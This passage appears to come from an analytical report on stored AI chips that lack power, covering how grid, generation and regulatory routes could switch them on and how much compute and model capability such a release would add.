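Stored chips are also more useful when a lot of power arrives at once, which is the case that worries people, than when it arrives gradually. Suppose a company receives enough new chips each month to use 100 MW. If it also gains 100 MW of power a month, the new chips can use all of it and the stored ones may never run. If it gains 1,000 MW at once, new chips would need ten months to use it all, and stored chips could use most of it in the meantime.

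### Running more chips at lower power

An operator can also put some stored chips to work before new electricity arrives by capping the power each chip draws. Performance usually falls more slowly than power draw, so more chips running at lower speed can do more work on the same supply. Ardestani and colleagues simulated this for large training runs on GB200s, using measurements of how the chips respond to lower power limits.

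| Power limit per chip | Performance per chip | Work done by the whole cluster on the same power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Cutting a GB200's power from 1,200 W to 1,000 W slows it only a little because some parts of the job don't benefit from the extra power. Its memory runs just as fast at 1,000 W, though it slows by 15% at 800 W. Chips also spend some of their time waiting for data from other chips, and extra power doesn't shorten that wait. Below about 1,000 W, performance falls more sharply, and each added chip needs its own share of networking and other equipment, so the total gain from adding chips shrinks.

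The cluster needs about 15% more chips to do 109% of the work if each chip runs at 95% of full performance. Suppose a company runs 100,000 GB200s at full power and has another 25,000 in storage, so *u* is 20%. By lowering the power limit to 1,000 W per chip, it could bring 15,000 chips out of storage and cut *u* to 8%. When enough power for all 125,000 chips arrived, running compute would rise by about 14% instead of 25%. Some of that 14% would come from lifting the power limit on chips that were already running.

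Capping helps only operators that have not already done it. Meta planned its cluster around a limit of 960 W, then raised it to 1,020 W after measuring how much power the racks drew. A company that plans its sites this way has little spare power left for stored chips.

For inference on older cards, the most efficient power limit can be much lower. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, tested 20 models and found that an A100 used the least energy per request at less than half its rated power. Each request then took about 20% longer but used roughly 30% less energy. Counting only the GPUs' own electricity use, a fixed power supply could run 71% more cards, which together would do 43% more work.

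But GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI. If the other equipment still drew as much power per card, each capped card and its share of that equipment would use 83% of the original power to do 83% of the original work, so capping would bring no gain. In practice, cooler chips need less cooling, so some of the gain would remain.

### Racks, cooling and cables

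Extra chips also need floor space and network connections. Meta had enough power for 86,000 GB200s but installed about 83,000, partly because its network switches had a limited number of ports.

Newer racks are much harder to power and cool than older ones. Meta budgets 17.7 kW for a rack of H100s and almost 50 kW for a rack of GB200s, which need liquid cooling. The building it used had only air cooling, so Meta had to place two racks of cooling equipment beside each rack of chips. Nvidia's Kyber racks, due in 2027, are meant to draw 600 kW each, according to a report cited in *EasyRider* (2026).

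A building's design can protect the value of the chips stored for it. If a building has waited three years for power, the racks its owner bought for it may fit better than anything then on sale, and refitting the building would take more time and money. But the stored chips can lose value if the owner redesigns the site for newer racks during the wait.

Old and new chips also work poorly together in a large training run. The chips have to synchronize, so the slowest ones slow down the rest. An operator would probably put stored chips in a separate cluster or use them for inference, where each group of chips can answer requests independently.

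### The dispute over useful life

Investors have been arguing about how quickly AI chips lose their value since November 2025, when Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. A company that depreciates a $3 million rack over six years records a cost of $500,000 a year. Over three years, it would record $1 million a year and report lower profits. Burry believes the hardware has an economic life of two to three years, while big cloud companies assume four to six, according to the National Law Review. He estimated that the longer schedules would reduce the companies' recorded costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

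According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia answered in a memo to analysts that its customers' depreciation schedules reflect how long they use the chips, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use. Those customers disagree somewhat about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

Physical wear has little effect on a stored accelerator's value. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from an American academic computing center that replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Software support sets a firmer limit on how long a chip stays useful. Nvidia dropped the Volta generation from its CUDA software in 2025, eight years after Volta launched, and support ends just as soon for a chip in a warehouse as for one in a data center.

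For most of 2026, rents supported Nvidia's position. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people had expected newer chips to push it down. In August CoreWeave disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March.

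Not every old chip did so well. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median listed rent for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and more than doubled, to $5.45, for the newest group. These medians are only a rough guide, because the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month. Measures can differ widely even for a single chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100's median advertised price at $3.53 in mid-October 2026, compared with $2.74 for transactions.

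The rental evidence is strong enough to reject a general rule that AI chips become worthless after two or three years, but it comes from chips that already have power. CoreWeave can keep running its A100s at little extra cost, whereas replacing them would mean buying new chips and perhaps refitting the hall. An A100 in a warehouse has no power yet, and any power that becomes available could go to a B200 instead. A power shortage can therefore make a stored chip almost worthless even as it keeps the same chip profitable in a data center.

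High rents also partly reflect the shortage. If a large release of chips reached the market, rents would probably fall, as they did for some contracts in late November. September estimates from Ornn's analysts already imply that Nvidia's B300 will rent for 43% of its current price in the fourth and fifth years from now.

### How fast the overhang fades

A stock of chips that stops growing can lose its share of the world's compute faster than it loses relative efficiency. If delivered compute doubles every eight months, as assumed earlier, a stock that makes up 25% of the total today would make up 12.5% after eight months and about 3% after two years.

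The stock keeps its value longer if new chips keep arriving while the company waits for power. Suppose a company receives enough chips each year to use 1 GW but can't switch any of them on. The table shows how much power current chips would need to do the same work as the whole stock, if efficiency improves by 40% a year.

| Length of the blockage | Power needed to run the stock | Power current chips would need for the same work |
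|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 GW | 0.85 GW |
| 2 years | 2 GW | 1.46 GW |
| 3 years | 3 GW | 1.89 GW |
| 5 years | 5 GW | 2.42 GW |

With steady deliveries, the last column never exceeds about 3 GW, however long the blockage lasts, because the older chips become less efficient relative to current ones almost as fast as new chips arrive. If deliveries doubled every year instead, most of the stock would always be recent, and on average it would do at least 67% as much work per megawatt as current chips. A pause in efficiency gains, like the one between Google's 2021 and 2023 TPUs, would also preserve the stock's value.

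A large and lasting overhang therefore requires data centres to wait several years for power while chip deliveries hold steady or grow. The buyer would have to keep paying for chips that earn nothing and fall further behind newer ones every year. Few companies would plan this, but one could end up doing it if power always seemed only a few months away.

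## How quickly a power limit can be lifted

Switching on the stored accelerators would take far less electricity than developers have requested from grid operators. At the power use per GPU of Meta's GB200 cluster, the $14 billion of racks that Amazon expected from August through November would need about 0.6 GW, and the 1.1 million Blackwell GPUs unaccounted for in Zitron's count would need about 1.9 GW. But the power has to reach finished buildings that suit the racks, and most ways of supplying it are slow.

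### Flexible grid connections

Utilities size their grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its power use in those hours could connect before anyone builds new power plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand grids could serve this way. They took several years of hourly data for 22 grid areas, which serve about 95% of American peak demand, and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total exceeded the area's seasonal peak, they cut the new load by the excess.

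By this method, the grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, or 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Giving up 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though most of the cuts would be partial and spread across about 85 hours. Owners should find this attractive. BloombergNEF estimates that AI computing can earn around $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. At that rate, losing 22 hours would cost about $53 million per gigawatt, or 3% of the cost of waiting one month for power.

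The estimate is an upper limit, and the spare capacity that data centers could actually use is probably well below it. The estimate assumes that power can flow freely within each grid area, but the line or substation that serves a particular data center may already be full. It also assumes that the power plants that met past peaks are available whenever demand is below the peak, but operators take plants out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn. Factories and other new users will also want some of the spare capacity.

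Rules slow this route down too. Connection procedures give no credit to projects willing to cover their own power needs for short periods, as Gillett (2026) complains in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Texas began to change that in June 2026, when its regulators approved a connection option for large users who let the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), reduce their consumption when local lines are overloaded. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) allows 8 to 12 months for the necessary system changes, so the option will not be ready before about February 2027. This route could plausibly add a few gigawatts nationwide in the first year after such rules take effect, mostly at sites that already have a substation.

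### Generating power on site

New gas turbines take too long to arrive to lift a power limit quickly. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites waiting lists of four to seven years. Solar panels with batteries take an estimated two years, including permits. When Newkirk and colleagues included the value of computing lost during construction, solar with batteries was the cheapest modeled option in 85% of American locations. That share fell to 55% when they assumed faster turbine delivery.

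Small generators can arrive much sooner. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. According to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*, xAI has begun removing 69 unpermitted turbines in Memphis ahead of a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Few companies could count on regulators to tolerate unpermitted turbines, and if many companies rushed to get mobile units, the supply would run out.

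Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can also be installed quickly. Bloom Energy said in July 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days, and it planned to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. A full year's production at that rate could power roughly all of the unexplained Blackwell GPUs, but other customers have placed orders too. Fuel cells also need a gas supply, and getting one can cause long delays, as at Project Jupiter.

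Batteries can power a data center with stored electricity during the hours when the grid has no spare capacity. In the Duke calculation, the average cut lasts less than two hours when users give up 0.25% of their consumption. The battery packs that Newkirk and colleagues model can run at full power for four hours. A battery could therefore make a flexible connection workable for an owner who refuses to slow down any chips.

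On-site power could plausibly add several gigawatts a year, judging by SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. But it will tend to reduce the stock of stored accelerators gradually, because generating equipment arrives only as factories ship it and each site needs its own fuel, permits and wiring.

### Converting Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners already have large, working grid connections, which many AI developers lack. The US Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, or an average of roughly 3 to 10 GW. Many miners also have experience shutting down when the grid is short of power.

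A bitcoin mine's buildings are much less useful to an AI developer than its grid connection. A typical mine is a fan-cooled shed without liquid cooling, backup power or the fast network that joins AI chips into a cluster. A developer may keep the substation and replace nearly everything else. When the miner Core Scientific agreed in June 2024 to host about 200 MW of CoreWeave's equipment, it expected the converted sites to start operating in the first half of 2025, up to a year after the agreement. Miners have signed many more such deals since, so the easiest sites are probably taken. A reasonable guess is that conversions will add another 1 or 2 GW within two years.

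A crash in the price of Bitcoin could make many miners switch off in the same week. Their electricity would become available immediately, but converting their sheds to house AI chips would still take months, and the conversions would finish at different times.

### Faster connection rules

Grid operators study how each large project would affect the network before they let it connect. The median wait for power plants rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked federal regulators to write national rules for large electricity users, and suggested that sites willing to reduce their consumption could get a study within 60 days.

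A fast study helps only if the developer submits usable information. Texas requires a model of how each site will behave during grid disturbances. ERCOT (2026) told regulators in August that it had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. Grid operators have good reason to be strict. In the summer of 2026, a transmission line tripped in PJM's area, which covers much of the eastern United States, and nearly 4 GW of data centers switched from the grid to backup power. Data Center World reports that PJM is now considering tighter requirements.

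Texas has replaced individual studies with a joint study of many projects, called Batch Zero. This is faster, but the results are not due until April 2027, and ERCOT expects to publish the final transmission plan that autumn. Under an earlier draft of the rules, described in Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*, developers would receive capacity year by year from 2028 to 2032. Rule changes like this could eventually free tens of gigawatts, but for most sites they shorten the wait from many years to several. States can also tighten their rules, as New York did in July when it halted approvals for new data centers for up to a year.

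### Sending chips abroad

An aircraft can carry a $3 million rack to another continent in a day or two. The owner may need an export licence, and customers may insist that their data stay in a particular country. But the main difficulty is finding somewhere to put the rack, because a country can have plenty of electricity and still lack halls with liquid cooling and fast network connections.

The chips could be running within a few months if a suitable hall is empty, but otherwise the owner faces a year or more of construction. Firebird.ai has launched a 300 MW site in Armenia, which would have room for about 170,000 GB200s at Meta's density, but the company presumably has its own chips or customers. The Persian Gulf states have larger ambitions, although Epoch AI warned in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI. Sending stored accelerators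 abroad might put a few hundred megawatts of them to use in a year, since each deal has to be negotiated separately.

### A limit that regulators could lift in one day

All of these routes involve physical work at each site, but officials can lift a purely legal limit for everyone at once. Texas now has such a limit. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to join the state's grid. In response, ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped, for now, approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power.

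The audit covers 250 to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT had already planned many of the checks, such as whether a developer controls its land, and the governor's order moved them to the start of the process. Projects that fail or do not respond will lose their place in Batch Zero.

BloombergNEF estimated that almost 49.8 GW of capacity is exposed to the pause, about a fifth of the data-center capacity that American developers are planning. That is more than the 30 GW that Epoch AI calculated for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but lifting the pause would not soon add that much running compute. More than 70% of the Texas capacity that BloombergNEF tracks is at an early stage, and the table shows that far less could start soon. The table combines figures from Abbott and BloombergNEF, both reported by Utility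 Dive, with ERCOT's count of eligible projects and the list of nearly finished sites it gave regulators.

| Texas demand in mid-2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| All requests to connect | 474 |
| Projects eligible for Batch Zero | about 205 |
| Data-center projects exposed to the pause | 49.8 |
| 17 sites that lacked only ERCOT's final approval, at full power | 6.6 |
| All data-center additions expected from April 2026 through March 2027 | 1.2 |

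Even the 17 nearly finished sites would not draw the full 6.6 GW as soon as the pause ended. ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, said their demand would increase over about five years (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). If they added equal amounts each year, they would need about 1.3 GW in the first. If 60% of that were for AI, as BloombergNEF assumes for delayed capacity, AI would use about 0.8 GW, enough for some 450,000 GB200s.

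The pause itself has held back only part of that. If it lasted from August 3 until the regulators' next scheduled meeting on it, on December 17, it would have delayed four and a half months of growth. On the same assumptions, that is 0.3 GW of AI capacity, or 170,000 GB200s. These chips are more likely than most to be in storage, because their owners expected power in 2026 and could not have foreseen the governor's order. Still, 0.3 GW is about 1% of Epoch AI's 30 GW.

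The pause also has large gaps. It exempts sites that ERCOT had already approved, sites that supply their own power and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*. Projects between 25 and 75 MW can also keep connecting. In April, ERCOT had 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of this size on record, totaling almost 8.8 GW, more than the 17 large sites combined. A company with chips to place could have sent some to an exempt site.

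Grid approvals were still on hold in early December. State environmental regulators had resumed their own permit reviews by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), but those permits do not entitle a site to grid power. On December 7, The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that the audit findings were still due later that week, and ERCOT's own deadline was December 10.

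Figures from before the pause suggest that sites are slow to get chips running after they receive approval for power. In April, large users in Texas were drawing 5.9 GW and had approval for another 3.2 GW that was not yet operating, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. More than a third of the approved capacity was therefore unused. Some of those sites were probably unfinished, and others were powering up one hall at a time.

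The grid may also be able to supply only part of a site's power at first. In an example from Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*, a developer asks for 500 MW and ERCOT offers 100 MW until new lines are ready. Large sites must be included in one of ERCOT's quarterly stability studies before they can start. ERCOT expected six sites totaling about 2 GW in the study for early 2027, and up to 17 sites totaling 6.9 GW in the next one. These figures are peak demand for the finished sites, so initial demand would be lower. A single decision in December could therefore lead to sites opening one after another over the following months and years.

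### China, where chips are scarcer than power

China has the opposite problem, with power to spare but too few good chips. Goldman Sachs forecast in November 2025 that the country would have about 400 GW of spare generating capacity by 2030, more than three times what the bank expected all the world's data centers to need. Since 2022, only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, against 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. American export controls restrict sales of the best chips, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough good ones.

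Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's best, but this matters less where electricity is plentiful. China would need fourteen more sites like Horinger to exceed the capacity of Colossus 2, and it is much more likely to run short of chips for them than of power.

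More electricity would therefore add little to the compute China has running, while a sudden supply of chips could add a lot. If the computing power of chips sold worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, the latest three months of sales make up about 20% of all the computing power sold so far. China has a tenth of that total, so if the United States lifted its export controls and Chinese buyers got half of the world's new chips, they could double their computing power in about three months.

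Other customers would compete for those chips, and Chinese companies would need suitable buildings to put them in. Supply would rise fastest if it started with chips that Nvidia or its partners had already made but not sold, like the H20s stranded in 2025 or the servers that were hard to sell in November 2026. Improvements at Chinese factories would add chips more slowly, because a manufacturer has to install equipment and reduce defects before its output rises.

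A jump of this kind would not show up in *u*, because China would have spare electricity beforehand rather than a large stock of stored accelerators.

### Many sites at once, or one after another

New substations, turbines, fuel cells and converted mines add power one site at a time. A rule change, as in Texas, or an emergency order could affect many sites at once. Under the Federal Power Act, the US energy secretary can order power plants to run during an emergency, and the order takes effect immediately. But such orders are usually meant to protect existing customers. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department allowed ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers, which reduced demand on the grid instead of making room for more chips.

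A government that regarded AI as a matter of national security could use emergency powers to let finished data centers run on their backup generators for months, or to give them priority over other electricity users. This might power several sites within weeks, but diesel generators are expensive and dirty to run continuously, and cutting off factories or homes to power AI would be very unpopular.

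Other demand for power could also fall. American electricity use fell by about 4% in the recession of 2009, and a similar fall now would free an average of roughly 19 GW, about ten times what the unexplained Blackwell GPUs would need. But the spare power would be scattered across the country, much of it far from any finished data center, and a recession would probably reduce spending on AI as well.

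After any of these events, workers would still have to install the chips. Colossus is again the fastest known example. According to xAI, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the company later added 100,000 GPUs in 92 days. Suppose half of the 1.1 million unexplained GPUs are stored near finished buildings that lack only permission to draw power. At xAI's pace, crews working at six sites in parallel would install these 550,000 GPUs in about three months. The sites would need almost 1 GW in total.

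Half of the stored chips could therefore start in about three months at the earliest. That is unlikely, because every site would need a finished building, matching racks and enough skilled workers, and all the sites would have to be held up by the same legal obstacle. The stock is probably spread among many companies that depend on different utilities, and some of their buildings are unfinished. A minimum of six to twelve months seems more realistic for a worldwide release, which would probably take one to three years without a common trigger.

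Even in the three-month case, ordinary growth would hide much of the increase. If running compute doubles every eight months, in step with delivered compute, it grows by 30% in three months. Releasing half of the stored accelerators would add another 6% if *u* started at 10%, or 17% if it started at 25%. A single company could see a sharper rise. If Amazon really had $14 billion worth of racks in storage and $50 billion worth of chips running, then with four suitable sites and xAI's speed it could add 28% to its running compute in about a quarter, on top of its normal growth.

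## How much capability the released compute would add

If a share *u* of delivered compute has no power, switching all of it on multiplies running compute by 1/(1 − *u*). Ordinary growth would eventually produce the same increase, and the time it would take is a good measure of how unusual the jump is. If compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, that time in years is

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *u*)) / ln(*g*).

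AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table also gives results for slower and faster growth.

| Unpowered share (*u*) | Running compute after a full release | Months of growth if *g* = 2 | Months if *g* = 2.6 | Months if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times as much | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.33 times as much | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
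| 50% | 2 times as much | 12 | 8.7 | 6.0 |

Powering up all the idle chips would only raise running compute to the level of deliveries, so it would never put developers ahead of where they would have been without the shortage. Running compute would grow more slowly during the shortage and then very fast as the idle chips came online. If buyers had ordered fewer chips because of the shortage, developers would still have less compute than they would have had without it, even after a full release.

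### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's estimates of *g* have come down over time. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of new capacity were growing roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, so a *g* of 2.6 fits the recent data well. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

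These figures suit the formula because they describe deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tries to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are online. It measures their capacity by theoretical peak speed, which can differ from how much work they do in practice.

The formula treats every chip as either running or waiting for power, but some are still being installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to start working, or about 12 million if they take six.

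Counting chips that are still being installed as already running makes the jump look too small. If 20% of delivered compute is being installed and another 25% lacks power, only 55% is running. Powering the idle 25% raises that to 80%, an increase of 45%. Counting the chips being installed as running would give an increase of only 33%, from 75% to 100%. The correction may be smaller today, since CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

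### Training a larger model

Scaling laws are empirical rules that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Performance improves smoothly but with diminishing returns, so that each doubling of compute brings a roughly similar gain. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses a simple version in which every doubling cuts a model's error rate on benchmarks by the same percentage. If that percentage were 10%, halving the error rate would take between six and seven doublings, or almost 100 times as much compute.

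*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how training compute affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.454, so doubling compute makes it about 37% longer.

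The next table applies this estimate to a release, assuming a developer increases the compute for its training run by the same factor as its running compute. The last column compares the gain with the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizons of the best models doubled every seven months.

| Unpowered share (*u*) | Increase in time horizon | Months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
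| 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 37% | 3.2 |

Releasing the idle chips would advance AI by fewer months than it would advance compute, because AI progress also depends on better algorithms, which the chips don't provide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the best models have been improving as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year, although physical compute has grown only about 4.5-fold. At the higher rate, doubling the hardware would add at most 2.4 months of progress.

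The 37% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 30 data points from two model families, Llama and Qwen, that are older than today's leading systems. The true gain at the frontier could be smaller, since the gains level off somewhat for the largest models, though less so once Whitfill and colleagues adjust for how efficiently each model used its compute. It could also be larger if current training methods use extra compute better than the older methods did.

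Training also takes time, which spreads out the effect of new hardware. Many runs now last more than 100 days, according to Epoch AI. If a company doubles its cluster halfway through a 100-day run, the run uses 1.5 times the planned compute. If it starts a new run on the doubled cluster instead, the model gets twice the compute but takes another 100 days to train, plus time for testing. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's compute would increase by 30% over those 100 days anyway.

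A company could get a bigger effect by putting all its released chips into one run. Suppose its largest run normally uses a fifth of its running compute. If *u* is 10%, the released chips equal 11% of running compute and would make that run 56% larger. By the estimate above, the resulting model's time horizon would be about 22% longer, instead of 5%.

But the company could have done this at any time, without a release, by moving the same number of chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that uses so much of its compute outside its largest runs probably has good reasons to, and would want to give that other work a share of any new chips.

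Stored chips would usually be recent enough for training. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that developers typically keep publishing frontier models trained on a leading chip until about 3.9 years after its release.

### Running more copies, or letting them think longer

The released compute could add inference capacity within days, because the models already exist. A lab with a third more chips can run a third more copies of its best model, or let each copy spend longer on a problem.

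*How much would longer reasoning help?* *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes inference as a second way to improve AI, after training, but the compute required rises steeply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how large the gains can be. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. OpenAI's o1, set to reason at length, scored 2.28, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 1.77, a gap equal to about eleven months of progress. Longer reasoning explains only part of that gap, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason well.

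Extra copies can also work on the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the lab can recognise a correct answer. Three attempts succeed 49% of the time and four succeed 59% of the time, so a lab that can afford three attempts would raise its success rate by ten percentage points if a release added a third more chips. Going from 12 attempts to 16 takes the same proportional increase in compute but raises the rate by only four points, from 93% to 97%.

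The stored chips may make up a larger share of inference capacity than *u*. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and better connections, which help with this work more than with simple calculations. If *u* is 25% and the stored chips are the most recent 3.6 months of deliveries, they would hold about 37% of agentic inference capacity, and releasing them would raise the capacity in use by 58%. This is still only 3.6 months of growth, but agentic inference capacity grows faster than raw compute.

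Customers would probably use much of the added compute. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI expected demand for inference to exceed supply and push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper models. The released compute would let some of those users return to larger models, and they would notice better AI even if no lab had trained a better model. The fall in rents in November suggests that this demand has become less urgent, at least for small groups of chips.

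### More experiments at once

Researchers use compute to test ideas for better algorithms, and most of these tests are much smaller than a full training run. A team with twice as many chips can run 20 two-week trials at a time instead of ten. But it still has to wait two weeks for the results, and it may need them to choose the next 20. The extra ten trials may also test weaker ideas than the first ten.

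Gan assumes, as a modeling choice rather than a measured result, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Under that assumption, a release that doubled research compute would speed up research by 41%, and a release with *u* at 25% would speed it up by 15%.

Whitfill and colleagues combine training and experiments in one model. For OpenAI, they use estimates in which researchers account for about two thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and compute for one third. Under these estimates, if the number of researchers stayed fixed, doubling compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen time horizons by about 51%, compared with 37% from doubling training compute alone. If algorithmic progress depended only on compute, the gain would be about 85%.

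Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms would take months to close half of the gap to their new path, and developers would then have to train models that use the improvements. Experiments are therefore unlikely to cause a jump in capability in the first few weeks, though they could turn out to be the most valuable use of the released chips. AI systems that do research might shorten the delay.

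### Who would get the chips

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The other 62% served other AI companies, open-weight models, advertising and recommendation systems, and scientific uses.

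The companies that own the chips often don't develop the leading models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Even a company that does both may divide its chips among many uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind gets about 46% of Google's running compute.

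The effect on the leading labs depends on how owners divide the released chips. Suppose *u* is 25%. If the five labs get 38% of the released compute, in line with their existing share, their compute rises by a third, like everyone else's. If they get all of it, their compute rises by 88%. The labs could outbid many other users, so the actual increase might well fall between these two figures.

A lab's compute can jump without any release of idle chips. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The chips were already running, so the deal did not increase the world's running compute.

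### One company with most of the stock

A small stock of idle chips can cause a large jump if one company holds most of it. Suppose that 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had been waiting for power and the rest were running. Suppose also that a company with as much running compute as OpenAI had held 80% of the waiting chips.

| | Before the release | After the release | Increase |
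|---|---|---|---|
| World | 18 million | 20 million | 11% |
| The company | 1.74 million | 3.34 million | 92% |

The company's increase is more than eight times the world's because almost half of its chips were in storage. The release formula also works for a single company, with *u* as the company's unpowered share (48% here) and *g* as its growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the release would add as much compute as 5.6 months of its usual growth. At the world's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, that would take 8.2 months. If the company scaled up its training to match, its models' time horizons would lengthen by about 34%, compared with 5% for a world-average developer.

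A stock that large would be hard to build up unintentionally. Epoch AI counts each GB200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the company would need about 630,000 GB200s in storage. At $3 million for a rack of 72, they would cost about $26 billion, nearly twice the value of all the racks forecast in Amazon's emails for August through November 2026. They would also need about 1.3 GW of data-center space that was ready except for power.

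Amazon's racks are a more realistic example. The $14 billion of racks would contain about 336,000 GPUs, or 850,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose all of them were in storage and Amazon rented them to Anthropic when power arrived. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate from the end of 2025, it would have had about 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026. The racks would add 20% to that, equal to a little over a month and a half of growth at that rate.

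Governments could concentrate compute much further. A national project that took over the five leading labs' chips at the end of 2025 would have had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Epoch AI concludes that a unified American project could greatly speed up AI progress. Most of such a project's advantage would come from chips that were already running.

### Training across distant sites

Released chips at separate sites can easily run copies of a finished model, but training one model across them is harder. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined whether developers could spread a 10 GW training run across the eastern United States. Its worked example uses 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. In 100 days, the network's GPUs, about 3.7 million in total, could do 100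 times as much computation as went into training Grok 4, the largest known run at the time.

The sites would divide the work using data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model should change in response. The sites then exchange and combine these changes, apply the same update to every copy, and move on to the next batch.

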